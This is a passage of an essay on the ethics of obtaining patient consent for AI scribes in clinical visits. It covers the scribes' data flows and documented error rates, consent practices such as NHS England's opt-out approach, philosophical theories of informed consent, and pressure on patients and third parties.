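# Whether Consent at the Medical Visit Authorizes AI Scribes

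## How AI scribes work, how they fail and how patients are asked

An AI scribe is software that records the conversation between a patient and a clinician, transcribes it and drafts the clinical note for the clinician to check. Hospitals and vendors also call it ambient AI or ambient voice technology because the microphone runs in the background. It is sold as a way to reduce paperwork. *Beyond human ears* (Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang, 2025) cites studies in which scribes cut documentation time by 20% to 30%, and another in which they saved 34 seconds a note. The paper estimates that about 30% of physician practices have adopted them.

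Patients often first hear of the scribe in the examination room, when the clinician asks if they mind. In this practice, called point-of-care consent, the clinic seeks the patient's spoken or signed agreement at the visit, just before turning on the scribe. Authorization is an act by which the patient makes permissible something that would otherwise wrong them. Whether point-of-care consent amounts to authorization depends partly on what the patient agrees to. The software does much more than a notepad, and some of the work may happen on another company's computers.

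### One visit, from microphone to record

Suppose a man sees his family doctor about a sore knee and brings his wife along. The doctor records the visit with an app on a phone or laptop, and the microphone picks up everyone in the room, including the wife. Where the audio goes next depends on the product. Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, studied 17 family doctors around Toronto who had used six products between them. All six were web applications, which ordinarily process audio on the vendor's servers, so an outside company would then hold a recording of the man's voice.

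Speech-recognition software then turns the sound into text, during the visit or after it, and most products try to label who is speaking. The vendor's system usually holds this transcript too. Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, played recordings of 14 simulated visits to five platforms and compared the transcripts with professional ones. One platform returned only an edited summary. Transcripts from the other four averaged 13.9 errors that could affect the note, and about a fifth of those errors appeared in the note.

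Next, a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text, drafts the note. *For the record*, a review of the technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, explains that transcription aims to reproduce what people said faithfully, while drafting requires judgment about what matters clinically and what can safely be left out. The model may also draw on the patient's existing health record, according to NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* (third version, July 2026). The draft stays in the vendor's application, or in the clinic's own software if the clinic has connected the two, until the doctor approves it.

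The doctor reads the draft, corrects it and signs it. The note then enters the electronic health record through a direct connection, or the doctor copies it in, and the clinic keeps it like any other note. A specialist who opens the chart a year later will take it as the doctor's account of the visit.

NHS England's March 2026 guidance on handling patient information, *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, lets a clinic delete the audio and transcript once a professional has signed off the summary, unless the clinic needs them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. Practice varies, and a New York physician interviewed for *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* (Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues, 2025) recalled the product team saying that the data would be stored for up to a year and that the team would study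 transcripts to improve the technology. Deleting the audio keeps a private conversation off a server, but the patient loses the best evidence for checking the note later.

A vendor can hold patient data without controlling it. Under British data law, the clinic should be the controller, meaning it decides why and how the data is processed, and the vendor should follow its instructions. A vendor that makes a significant part of these decisions itself may become a joint controller. NHS England tells clinics to make sure that vendors use patient data only for the individual's care.

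### Where notes go wrong

In most audits, the most common error is omission. One of Anderson's simulated patients was pregnant, had noticed her baby moving less, and reported an aspirin allergy. Two of the five platforms left out the allergy.

AI scribes can fabricate clinical details. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran identical consultations through three commercial scribes. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, but one product's note recorded a definite aspirin allergy. A doctor who relied on that note could withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Two of the products also recorded physical examinations in their notes of telephone calls. In another consultation, the clinician proposed a thumb splint but immediately changed to a wrist brace, and two products' notes recorded that the splint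 had been applied.

AI scribes can also confuse who is speaking or whom they are speaking about. One of the Toronto doctors described a visit where a man's wife mentioned that her leg hurt too, and the scribe put her leg pain in his note. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a draft from a real visit in California that listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's own.

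A microphone also misses what people show or already know but don't say. Patients point and say that it hurts "here", so another Toronto doctor began asking them where "here" was. A third doctor saw a patient with metastatic cancer for a visit about weight loss, nutrition and blood pressure. Both knew about the cancer but neither mentioned it, and it did not appear in the note. Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, built a scribe that worked from smart-glasses video and tested it on 100 simulated medication histories. It got 98% of 2,160 data points right with video and 81% with sound alone. For the strength and form of each medicine, the figures were 97% and 28%. The comparison somewhat favors video, because every simulated patient had the medicine packets at hand and the team had tuned the scribe's instructions on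 video recordings.

Accents and interpreters introduce errors that affect some patients more than others. Topaz and colleagues cite studies in which speech recognition made more mistakes with Black patients than with white ones, and NHS England warns that performance varies with regional accents, second-language speakers and speech disorders. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) played two scribes five scripted Spanish–English encounters containing 20 deliberate interpreter mistakes. One scribe carried 11 of the mistakes into its notes and the other 12. In one encounter, the interpreter left out the patient's remark that they did not hear well, and one scribe wrote "no other hearing problems". Mistakes in interpreting the patient reached the notes far more often (8 and 10 out of 10) than mistakes in interpreting the clinician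 (3 and 2 out of 10). The sample is tiny, but a clinician who speaks no Spanish is unlikely to catch such an error when reviewing the note.

Clinicians' review of the notes is supposed to catch the remaining errors. In May 2026 Ontario's auditor general criticised the scribes that the province had approved for doctors, and the responsible minister, Stephen Crawford, replied that practitioners will always review the notes (105.9 The Region, *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool*, 2026). *From authoring to editing*, a paper on how trainee doctors should use scribes, argues that this reassurance assumes both that the reviewer is competent at reviewing and that the review happens. It concludes that the published evidence addresses neither assumption.

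The California pilot gives some hints about how carefully physicians check drafts. Physicians left 143 of 960 notes (14.9%) unedited. That alone does not prove carelessness, since they found nothing wrong with about two thirds of the drafts they formally rated. The variation between physicians is harder to attribute to the quality of the drafts, since one changed 1.9% of the words on average and another 69.3%. *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* lists obstacles to good checking, including lack of time and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output. Anderson and colleagues observe that omissions are especially hard to catch because the clinician has to remember what is missing. Topaz and colleagues illustrate the consequences of failed review with an example from older dictation software. A report that somebody had presumably signed read "no vascular flow" where the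 doctor had meant "normal vascular flow", and the patient had an unnecessary procedure.

### How often it happens

Fox and colleagues have made the most thorough count so far. They ran 142 consultations through the three products in the summer of 2026 and collected 565 notes. An AI model searched each note twelve times for possible errors. Two models from different developers then tried to refute every candidate that looked important, and a third settled disagreements. Of 5,898 candidates, 618 survived. Of the 565 notes, 177 (31.3%, 95% confidence interval 27.0 to 35.6) contained at least one surviving error. Without knowing the verdicts, a physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 sampled findings and an outside clinician upheld 12 of 12.

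Several features of the study's design affect that figure. The study included no real patient visits. The largest group of consultations paired real clinicians with actors, and the team wrote 40 of the scenarios itself, though those produced fewer faulty notes than the rest. The products also had no access to patient records, so their notes contained invented names, sexes and dates that a connected system might have filled in. Excluding those two classes of error lowers the rate to 24.8%.

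The standard of review matters more than any of this. Fox and colleagues had one of the two models rejudge the same candidate errors in 115 of the notes, this time keeping anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record. The share of notes with an error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. The researchers decline to call either figure the true rate. "One in three" is best read as a count under a demanding standard of proof, and almost every draft had something worth fixing.

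*Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analysed comments that physicians at a large American hospital system typed into the scribe app during live use, covering 50,123 visits and 470 physicians. Only 467 visits drew a written comment, and those came from just 55 physicians, one of whom sent 151. After 77 comments that did not concern safety were removed, medication errors made up 18.5% of the remainder, and statements or histories attributed to the wrong person made up 9.5%. These are shares of complaints, and they can't be converted into an error rate per visit because 415 physicians submitted nothing and a doctor can fix an error without reporting it. The comments do show that wrong drugs and wrong speakers appear in notes from ordinary clinics as well as in simulations. In the survey *Ambient AI in primary care*, 32% of 141 British general practitioners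 who used scribes also reported errors often or always.

Other measurements count different things, which is one reason their percentages differ so much. Ontario's auditor general reviewed tests in which 20 approved products each processed two simulated conversations, according to Ars Technica's *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026), and Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026) reported the counts. Asgari and colleagues, whose results appear in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, had clinicians go sentence by sentence through notes written by language models and mark them up.

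| Source | Material | Unit counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | 356 drafts from real visits, rated by the treating physicians | Notes | Omission in 18%, fabrication in 11.5%, an error with potential for serious harm in 5.3% |
| Anderson and colleagues | 5 platforms, 14 simulated visits | Key clinical facts | 26.3% missing or wrong; omissions were 76.3% of errors |
| Canadian Healthcare Technology, on the Ontario audit | 20 products, 2 simulated conversations | Products | 12 recorded a different drug; 9 fabricated information or treatment suggestions |
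| Asgari and colleagues | 12,999 note sentences | Sentences | 1.47% fabricated; omission rate 3.45% |

The rate in the last row looks low beside the others largely because it is measured per sentence. If 1.47% of sentences contain a fabrication and fabrications occur independently, a 25-sentence note has about a 31% chance of containing at least one. Real errors probably cluster, which would lower that chance. The Ontario result is based on only two conversations, which is enough to show that a product can get a drug wrong but far too few to show how often it does.

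Physicians' notes also contain errors. Fox and colleagues cite one vendor's own comparison, which found fabrications in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. In a Veterans Health Administration study described in RT Magazine's *AI Scribe Tools Inferior to Human Clinician Notes*, 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from the same recorded visits, and the clinicians' notes were consistently better.

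Nearly all these figures are for drafts. Patients presumably care more about the chance that a wrong statement stays in the signed record, but there is little evidence on this. Anderson and colleagues note that nobody has systematically tested how well clinicians proofread scribe notes in real practice. The closest evidence they offer comes from studies of dictation software, which found errors in 4.8% to 71% of signed notes.

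### Asking and telling

Clinics seek agreement in several ways. The clinician may ask aloud as the visit begins. The patient may sign a form about the scribe, or a general consent-to-treatment form at registration that includes a line about recording. The clinic can also send a message days ahead through the patient portal, the website where patients see results and book appointments. A poster in the waiting room only informs patients and doesn't ask for their agreement. Lawrence and colleagues reviewed health systems' public documents and found that spoken consent was more common than signed consent. The doctors in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a pilot in home palliative care, chose spoken consent because signing was hard for patients with limited function.

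Under an opt-in rule, the scribe stays off unless the patient agrees to it, while under an opt-out rule, the clinician uses it unless the patient objects. Opt-out depends on notice, which means telling patients that a scribe is in use without asking them to agree. It usually rests on implied consent, which is inferred when an informed patient does not object. NHS England uses the opt-out approach. Clinicians need not ask for explicit consent, but they must tell patients about the scribe at the start of the session and respect a refusal. Posters, waiting-room screens and the clinic's privacy notice supplement what the clinician says.

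In NHS England's sample script, clinicians tell patients that a tool will record the conversation and automatically take notes, that the clinician will review the notes and the recording will then be deleted, and that the tool makes no decisions about care. The script does not use the term "AI" or mention an outside company or the possibility of errors. It refers patients to the privacy notice for more information. A patient might hear every word and still be unable to say who processes the audio. This illustrates the difference between disclosure, which is what patients are told, and comprehension, which is what they can correctly state about what they agreed to. NHS England leaves much of the rest to institutional review, in which a hospital committee, regulator or ethics board assesses a scribe before it is used with patients.

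### Five things a yes might cover

A patient who says "sure, go ahead" could be agreeing to any of the following, and agreeing to one does not mean agreeing to the next.

1. **Being recorded.** The device captures the patient's voice and those of any companions, along with whatever they let slip about other people. Some places have an all-party consent law, which forbids recording a private conversation unless everyone in it agrees. There the doctor would need a yes from the wife as well.

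2. **Processing by a vendor.** An outside company receives the audio and turns it into text. Someone could be happy for their doctor to keep a recording and still object to a company having it, and patients have gone to court over what vendors do with recordings.

3. **An AI-drafted record.** A language model composes text on which other clinicians will rely, subject to a check of unknown quality. This would remain an issue even if the audio never left the building.

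4. **Secondary use.** The term covers any use of recordings or transcripts beyond the patient's own care, such as training a vendor's models. Using stored audio to audit the scribe's accuracy counts too, though few patients would put it in the same class. Hospitals may label such audits quality improvement, work that aims to better a service and is therefore usually exempt from the consent rules for research.

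5. **Later functions.** NHS England lists products that assign clinical codes, write referral letters and suggest next steps. Participants in *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* described a scribe that prompted clinicians about assessments they had missed, including the assessment of risk. A vendor can add such functions after the patient has said yes, and NHS England wants safeguards against users instructing a note-taking product to suggest diagnoses.

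## What consent must include to authorize an AI scribe

A patient who says "sure, go ahead" to an AI scribe may understand little more than that the doctor's phone will record the visit. Philosophers disagree about whether that is enough to authorize the scribe. They built their theories of consent around surgery and drug trials, so applying them to scribes takes some interpretation.

### Authorizing and merely going along

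Textbooks usually list five elements of informed consent: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and consent itself. *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* (Faden and Beauchamp, 1986) argues that the list describes what institutions check for and does not define consent. For example, a physician who becomes a patient could give well-informed consent to a familiar procedure without being told anything.

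They think "informed consent" has two meanings. The first is autonomous authorization, in which a patient intentionally gives a professional permission to carry out a proposal, while substantially understanding it and not being substantially controlled by anyone else. The second is effective consent, which is agreement that satisfies the rules of a hospital or legal system. Either can occur without the other. In their example, nineteen-year-old Carol thinks carefully and agrees to give her twin a kidney, in a state where the age of consent to surgery is twenty-one. She has authorized the operation, but her consent has no legal effect. The reverse can happen under a North Carolina statute they describe, which treats a signed form as valid if a reasonable person would have understood the disclosure, even if the patient did not.

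Point-of-care consent easily qualifies as effective consent, which means consent that satisfies the institution's rules. If the clinic's policy is to ask aloud and note the answer in the chart, a noted yes is enough. Authorization requires more. A patient who authorizes something uses his own authority to give the doctor a right to act, and he accepts some responsibility for what follows. A patient who submits to a doctor's instruction does neither. Faden and Beauchamp compare him to a child who submits to a spanking from the school principal. Either patient might say "sure," so a note of that answer in the chart can't show whether he authorized the scribe.

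They compare sets of rules rather than demanding that consent rules produce an autonomous authorization every time or naming an acceptable percentage. Other things being equal, the better set produces more autonomous authorizations, disqualifies fewer of them on formal grounds and lets through fewer agreements that are not autonomous. The burden on clinicians and the effects on patients' welfare also count, but anyone who defends rules that fall short of the ideal has to justify the shortfall. By this standard, a hospital's policy of asking a ten-second question has to be judged against other policies, not merely by whether staff asked the question or whether a few patients were confused.

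### Setting a duty aside

Manson and O'Neill (2007) criticize the tendency to picture information as a substance that flows from doctor to patient. In *How to rethink informed consent*, the fourth chapter of *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics*, they call this the conduit/container model and object that it hides the act of communicating. According to a review of the book, *Neil C. Manson and Onora O'Neill* (2008), they think the usual standards for consent have become so demanding that doctors must either ignore them or stop work.

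Manson and O'Neill's alternative begins with the duties people already owe each other, such as the duty not to cut someone. A patient who agrees to an operation waives that duty for that surgeon and that operation. How much he needs to know depends on what he is waiving. He waives far less for a pulse check than for open-heart surgery, so a single strict standard for both makes no sense. Manson and O'Neill also hold that consent can never be fully specific and that more specific consent is not always ethically better.

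For a scribe, then, one has to work out which duties the patient's consent waives. A doctor ordinarily should not record a patient without his agreement, so recording needs a waiver. She must also keep what he tells her confidential, but confidentiality allows some others to handle the information, as laboratories and billing offices do every day. If the vendor only processes audio for the clinic and owes the same secrecy, the patient may have nothing further to waive. But if the vendor trains its models on the recording, it uses his words for its own ends, which confidentiality would normally forbid. The review quotes the book's privacy advice to worry less about the kind of information and more about what people do with it.

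For small waivers, this is probably easier to satisfy than autonomous authorization. But Dougherty (2020), in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, reads Manson and O'Neill as requiring a meeting of minds, in which the patient understands whatever the clinician had to disclose. A clinician may have less to disclose about a scribe than about heart surgery, but on this reading the patient still has to understand it.

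O'Neill (2001) argues in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* that people consent to specific propositions, and that their consent does not transfer even to closely related ones. A patient may agree that the computer will take notes without agreeing that a company will receive a recording of his voice, although in many clinics both statements describe the same event.

### Whether he has to understand it

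Sreenivasan (2007), in *Does Informed Consent to Research Require Comprehension?*, doubts that valid consent requires comprehension. Many people in clinical trials misunderstand basic facts about them, and if that invalidated their consent, researchers would have to stop a great many otherwise ethical trials. He thinks the standard view, which requires comprehension, mistakes an ethical aspiration for a minimum requirement and makes investigators wholly responsible for what participants understand. In his view, researchers must still disclose the information. Miller and Wertheimer (2011), in *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent*, also reject autonomous authorization as the test of valid consent.

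Bromwich (2014) explains in *Understanding, interests and informed consent* that Sreenivasan's argument covers only trials that have passed independent review and whose benefits to the participant are enough to outweigh the risks. In these trials, the participant's ignorance does not harm her clinical interests because other people have already protected them. Bromwich replies that very few trials qualify, since research usually adds blood draws or scans that do not benefit the participant. She adds that the argument cannot be extended to everything that is merely low-risk, because it would lose the premise that made ignorance harmless.

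Using a scribe to write the patient's own note might pass this test if doctors listen better when they aren't typing. But that it passes is not obvious, because much of the benefit is the doctor's saved time, and there is little evidence on how many errors remain in signed notes. Training a vendor's models would fail the test, since the patient gets little or nothing from it directly.

Millum and Bromwich (2021), in *Informed Consent*, argue that valid consent requires only minimal understanding. They ask readers to imagine a researcher testing a drug that has risks A, B, C and D. In one version, she knows only about A and B, discloses both and warns that there may be others. In the other, she also knows about C but does not disclose it. The participant understands the same things in both versions, yet his consent seems valid only in the first, where she was honest. They conclude that the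 main purpose of disclosure is to stop one person from controlling another's decision by withholding facts. A clinician must therefore disclose what she knows if she has reason to think it is relevant to the patient's decision and judges that he would reasonably expect to hear it.

Millum and Bromwich think that, to consent validly, a patient must understand only that someone is asking for his consent, how to give or refuse it, and what he is consenting to. He understands what he is consenting to if he knows how his consent changes what the other person may do. For example, someone who agrees to let a nurse draw blood has agreed to a needle in the arm and the loss of a small amount of blood, so his consent does not cover the nurse taking two pints. On their view, he can consent validly without understanding the risks. Clinicians also have a duty to help people decide well, they think, and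 it grows with the stakes, but breaching it does not make the consent invalid.

Dougherty asks for more. Suppose officials dig up hazardous waste, and a pedestrian is hurt taking a shortcut through the site. Whether the officials can cite his choice in their defense depends partly on whether they warned him. Similarly, a clinician can't rely on a yes that she got only because she didn't give the patient information she owed him. She need only take reasonable steps to inform him, and a patient who ignores a reasonable information sheet is responsible for his own ignorance.

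Dougherty adds that the patient must be in a good enough position to choose, regardless of who is to blame if he is not. For example, a medic might find a refugee trapped under rubble, with no language in common. The refugee gives a thumbs-up to being moved, unaware that it carries a 50% risk of paralysis and that there are other options. Although the medic has done everything possible to explain, the thumbs-up is not valid consent. So a patient needs some understanding of the major risks, the benefits and the alternatives, which Millum and Bromwich do not require.

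The two accounts also disagree about cases where the clinician doesn't know a relevant fact. Suppose the vendor keeps recordings for a year and the doctor has never read the contract. On Millum and Bromwich's view, she can't control the patient's decision by withholding something she doesn't know, so his consent may be valid, although she has arguably neglected a professional duty to know her tools. On Dougherty's view, she has a duty to disclose what she could reasonably be expected to know, so the patient's consent is invalid if knowing how long recordings are kept would have changed his answer.

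Dougherty's version seems to fit scribes better. The clinic signs the contract and decides what to tell its doctors, and it should not be able to keep patients' consent valid by not informing its own staff. Millum and Bromwich could answer that the clinic is then the one exercising control. That reply works only if the clinic, as well as the doctor in the room, has a duty to disclose.

### What a half-understood yes would cover

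Suppose the clinic gave the man a clear one-page sheet that covered all five matters, from the recording to functions the vendor might add later. He had time to read it but only skimmed it. He understood that the doctor's computer would record the visit and write the notes, and he said yes.

| Does his yes cover it? | Faden and Beauchamp | Manson and O'Neill | Sreenivasan | Millum and Bromwich | Dougherty |
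|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being recorded | Yes, if he did more than submit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Processing by a vendor | Not if it would have mattered to him | Perhaps nothing to waive, if the vendor works only for the clinic | Yes, if reviewers found the scribe good for him | Yes, if "recording" is understood to include it | Probably, since he chose not to read |
| AI-drafted record | Not if the errors would have mattered to him | Probably | Yes, on the same condition | Yes | Yes, unless the risk is major |
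| Secondary use | No | No | No | No | Probably not |
| Later functions | No | No | Not without a new review | No | Only the kinds he had in mind |

The disagreement is mostly about the rows on the vendor and the draft. For the vendor, it matters whether sending audio to a company is a separate act or just part of how the doctor records. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* says that a person always consents to an act under some description. If "record the visit" ordinarily includes sending audio to a company's servers, as "draw blood" includes using a needle, then the man has agreed to it. Many people know that phone apps work this way, but others will picture something like a tape recorder that stays in the doctor's desk. For them, the description leaves out the part they would object to.

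Millum and Bromwich read Faden and Beauchamp as requiring a patient to understand whatever that patient would consider relevant to the decision, so the requirement varies from patient to patient. A man who does not care who transcribes his visit needs to know less about the vendor than a woman whose ex-husband works for the vendor. This is sensible, but it is awkward for a clinic that uses the same script with everyone.

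Under Millum and Bromwich's account, the clinic must disclose that AI scribes make mistakes, but the patient need not understand this. Dougherty would want the patient to understand it if the risk is major. In the California pilot, some drafts the scribes wrote contained potentially serious errors, but the risk that remains after correction depends on how carefully the doctor checks the draft. On Dougherty's account, a patient's consent could therefore be valid with one doctor and doubtful with another who uses the same product and the same consent wording.

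On almost every view, the patient's consent does not cover secondary use, because "record the visit and write my notes" does not describe training a commercial product. Dougherty's view comes closest to allowing it, since the man had the sheet and chose not to read it. But Dougherty tentatively thinks that a person must understand the basic nature of the act he permits, and building software for other customers is a different act from writing notes about the man's knee. Patients can also care about secondary use for reasons unrelated to risk. Dougherty imagines a research participant who wants no connection with tobacco companies and doesn't know that one is paying for the study. Some patients may similarly not want to help a technology company.

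Consenting to a scribe that may later gain new functions resembles another of Dougherty's cases, in which Taylor asks Cameron for permission to surprise him and Cameron agrees. Cameron has plausibly permitted the range of things people usually mean by a surprise, which doesn't include a punch. Likewise, a patient who agrees to "a tool that helps with my paperwork" may have agreed to let it write a referral letter, but probably not to let it suggest diagnoses.

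The discussion so far assumed that patients receive a clear information sheet. If the clinic says nothing about the vendor or the scribe's errors, its consent process is harder to defend even under the less demanding theories. Sreenivasan requires disclosure, and Millum and Bromwich ask what the patient would expect to hear. NHS England's sample script mentions neither point and refers patients to the privacy notice. That may be too little, since Millum and Bromwich criticize consent forms that look like a website's terms and conditions. People are used to agreeing to such documents without reading them, so the format suggests that nobody expects them to understand.

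### The dictation machine

An AI scribe may not need consent. For decades, doctors dictated notes that outside companies often typed up, and hardly anyone thought to ask the patient. Faden and Beauchamp themselves say that many routine, low-risk decisions should remain the physician's, even when doctor and patient trust each other and share decisions. The choice of note-taking equipment looks like one of those routine decisions.

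Gerke and Simon (2025), in *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies' Influences*, give the American legal version of this argument. The doctrine of informed consent typically concerns risks that a reasonable patient would weigh when deciding about a treatment. They cite the legal scholar I. Glenn Cohen for the view that, with a few exceptions, physicians need not disclose even AI that helps them recommend treatments. If that is right, physicians probably do not have to tell patients about software that plays no part in treatment decisions.

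A scribe is also unlikely to count as a procedure or treatment, and Gerke and Simon think that federal law probably does not class it as a medical device if it only transcribes. Newer rules don't generally require physicians to disclose a scribe either. A federal transparency rule for certain predictive algorithms applies to developers and typically not to physicians. California requires disclosure when AI generates clinical messages to patients, but not if a physician has read and reviewed them. Gerke and Simon stress that their conclusion covers only one legal doctrine. Laws against recording people may still require consent, and they think physicians' ethical duty to disclose is probably broader than any legal one.

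The ethical comparison with dictation has a weakness, because an AI scribe records the patient, while a dictation machine records the doctor, usually after the patient has left. The objections to secretly taping someone therefore apply to the scribe but not to dictation. The scribe's vendor may also receive everything the patient said, including details the doctor would have tactfully left out of the summary a typist heard.

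Dictation is a better precedent for the drafting. Dictated notes also contained errors, sometimes harmful ones, and patients had no veto over them. If the doctor checks the AI draft, it is hard to see why the patient should have a veto over how she produced the note. But a dictating doctor decides what matters before any text exists, while a doctor with a scribe starts from the software's selection. The legal argument also weakens with each new function, because a product that suggests next steps no longer "just transcribes".

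The dictation argument can justify using AI to draft the record without seeking consent, if the doctor actually reviews the draft, but it can't justify recording the visit or secondary use without consent. A doctor who dictated a summary after the visit and had a language model tidy it up could rely on the argument almost entirely.

Gerke and Simon also point out a practical drawback of treating AI scribes as mere equipment. Doctors who have no duty to explain the risks have less incentive to learn about them. They may then be unable to answer a patient's simple question, and the patient could reasonably wonder what else the doctor hasn't looked into.

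### Leaving it to the doctor

Some patients don't want an explanation. They say "whatever you think best" and mean it. Faden and Beauchamp accept that a patient can autonomously authorize a physician to make all treatment decisions. If a patient can leave decisions about surgery to a physician, they should also be able to leave the physician to decide whether to use an AI scribe.

In *Waiver or Understanding?*, Crisp summarizes a lecture in which Sreenivasan defended a similar view. In many jurisdictions, people who join randomized trials may waive disclosure, and Sreenivasan argued that doing so can be reasonable. One person may have a firm view of which facts matter and not want to be given many others. Another may be dying and fear that the details will put her off a treatment that could help her. An altruist may have the same fear about a treatment that could help other people. Sreenivasan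 argued that forcing the information on them, or excluding them if they refuse it, would violate the autonomy that informed consent is supposed to respect. Crisp finds the arguments powerful but notes that a defender of the standard view could dispute Sreenivasan's conception of autonomy.

Delegation of this kind is legitimate when the patient knows that he is delegating.

 

Faden and Beauchamp hold that a person gives informed consent only if he understands that he is taking on responsibility and authorizing someone else to proceed. They report an American survey in which 21% of respondents said they had no understanding of the term "informed consent." One of the most common answers was that patients agree to let the doctor do whatever is necessary or best. Many patients would therefore describe their own consent as leaving the decision to the doctor. Some of them have chosen to do so,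 while others are doing what they assume patients do.

A patient who delegates also needs a rough idea of what he is handing over. Dougherty argues that people can take responsibility for risks they don't understand in detail, provided they know roughly how likely and how bad the outcomes are. A patient who says "I don't need the details" waives the details about where the recording goes only if he has heard that it goes to an outside company.

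*Neil C. Manson and Onora O'Neill* reports that Manson and O'Neill want relations between doctors and patients to rest on intelligently placed trust, backed by a workable system of accountability. The man has good reason to trust his doctor to examine his knee and to correct a note about it. He has much less reason to trust her assessment of a software contract that she may never have seen. For that, he would have to trust whoever vetted the product. Delegation therefore works fairly well for the AI-drafted record and badly for secondary use.

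### Saying yes to one's own doctor

Gerke and Simon discuss the case of XY, a patient who reads the consent form before a routine visit and declines the scribe. XY wants to ask whether cannabis and psychedelic mushrooms might be causing some new symptoms, and does not want the question recorded. The form says that refusing will not interfere with care. At the clinic, a medical assistant remarks that most patients consent. The physician, Dr M, explains that the technology now does the documentation and asks, "Is there something specific you're concerned about?" XY hesitates and gives in. Later, when Dr M asks whether XY has any other concerns, XY says no.

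Nobody threatened XY, and these theories allow consent to be valid under some pressure. Faden and Beauchamp require it to be substantially, but not completely, free of control. Dougherty describes a popular account of coercion on which a proposal is coercive if rejecting it would leave the person below a certain baseline, such as what others owe him. XY was owed ordinary care without a recording, so on this account the request was coercive if Dr M would have given a worse visit after a refusal, but not if refusing would only have caused a moment's irritation. XY could not have known which would happen, and Gerke and Simon suggest that a patient in this position might fear being labelled "difficult".

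Patients can voluntarily agree to a request from their own doctor. Almost everyone accepts that they can consent to surgery, where the imbalance of power is at least as great. But surgeons recommend operations for the patient's benefit, whereas a scribe mostly saves the doctor time. Asking to use one is closer to asking a favor, and because the patient needs the doctor's goodwill, he may agree for reasons unrelated to recording. Gerke and Simon expect this pressure to be greatest for patients with low health literacy, patients from cultures that value deference to authority, and those who cannot easily find another clinician.

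XY's case is worse than most because XY had already refused, without being rushed and for a good reason. Dougherty argues that a refusal can take effect under less demanding conditions than a consent. The reason, Bromwich explains, is that an uninformed refusal may deprive someone of a benefit but leaves her rights intact, whereas consent permits what would otherwise violate them. A clinic can therefore accept a poorly informed refusal without asking for reasons. Dr M's question made XY defend a decision that required no justification, and XY's agreement afterward looks much more like submission than authorization.

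Gerke and Simon recommend a short video about the tool's benefits and risks, staff who can answer questions about it, and a portal where patients can read their notes and learn how to have them corrected. They warn against making patients feel that catching errors is their job. These measures mostly improve what patients know. Keeping a workable way for doctors to write notes without the scribe would probably do more to make consent voluntary, because doctors would have less reason to press patients to agree.

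### The wife, the brother and the child

The man's consent does not authorize recording his wife. Faden and Beauchamp describe authorizing something as using whatever right, power or control one has, and he has no such control over recordings of her voice. According to *Advance research directives*, once one person permits another to do something, a third party has neither a duty nor a right to stop it. His consent therefore means she can't object on his behalf, but she can still object on her own. The doctor should ask her too, even where no all-party consent law requires it. She has a stake in the written note as well as the audio, since at the Toronto visit a wife's leg pain ended up in her husband's note.

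People the patient only mentions are in a different position. Suppose he says that his brother has gout and drinks heavily. Doctors have always asked about relatives' health and written down the answers without the relatives' permission. This makes sense on Manson and O'Neill's approach, because a patient who tells his own doctor about his family does not ordinarily breach a duty that only the brother could waive. A scribe records more than a doctor would usually write in the chart, perhaps including the brother's name and an unflattering story about him. But if the clinic uses the recording only for the patient's care and then deletes it, little changes for the brother.

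Secondary use changes more, since a company then exploits information about a man who has never heard of it, and the patient cannot give permission for him. A clinic cannot realistically call everyone a patient mentions, so protecting these people requires limits on what the clinic and vendor may do. Removing names offers only limited protection. Gerke and Simon note that HIPAA, the American health privacy law, does not apply to properly de-identified data, and that others can re-identify such data relatively easily by combining it with other datasets.

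Someone else must consent on a child's behalf. *Who Is in the Room?* (De Masi, Manzano and colleagues, 2026) considers AI systems that record voice and video in pediatric emergencies, where parents are unable to weigh a request properly and staff are recorded too. A single recording may be used for documentation, debriefing, training and algorithm development, and consent to one use does not extend to the others. The paper proposes that the hospital record on its own authority during the emergency and contact the family within 48 hours. The family could then allow or refuse each use separately, and the most restrictive settings would apply until they answered.

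This is a position paper that didn't test a working system, and recording a resuscitation on video is far more intrusive than recording a conversation about a knee. But separating the purposes would be easier in an ordinary clinic. The doctor needs an answer about recording before the visit starts, but the question about model training can wait. Someone other than the doctor could ask it after the patient has gone home and has nothing to lose by saying no.

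## What experiments show about understanding consent forms

Most theories of consent require patients to understand something, but they disagree about how much. No published study appears to have tested what patients can correctly state about an AI scribe after agreeing to one. A 2025 article by Lawrence and colleagues, which they believed was the first to evaluate consent conversations about scribes, dealt with people's experiences of those conversations. The nearest evidence comes from tests of thousands of people who joined clinical trials, faced surgery or signed up to a website. Their scores depend a good deal on how researchers asked the questions.

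### Ways to test the same patient

Suppose a researcher questions the man with the sore knee after he has agreed to the scribe. She could ask him to explain in his own words what happens to the recording, ask whether the statement "An outside company processes the recording" is true, or have him choose from four answers. He might fail the open question and pass the other two.

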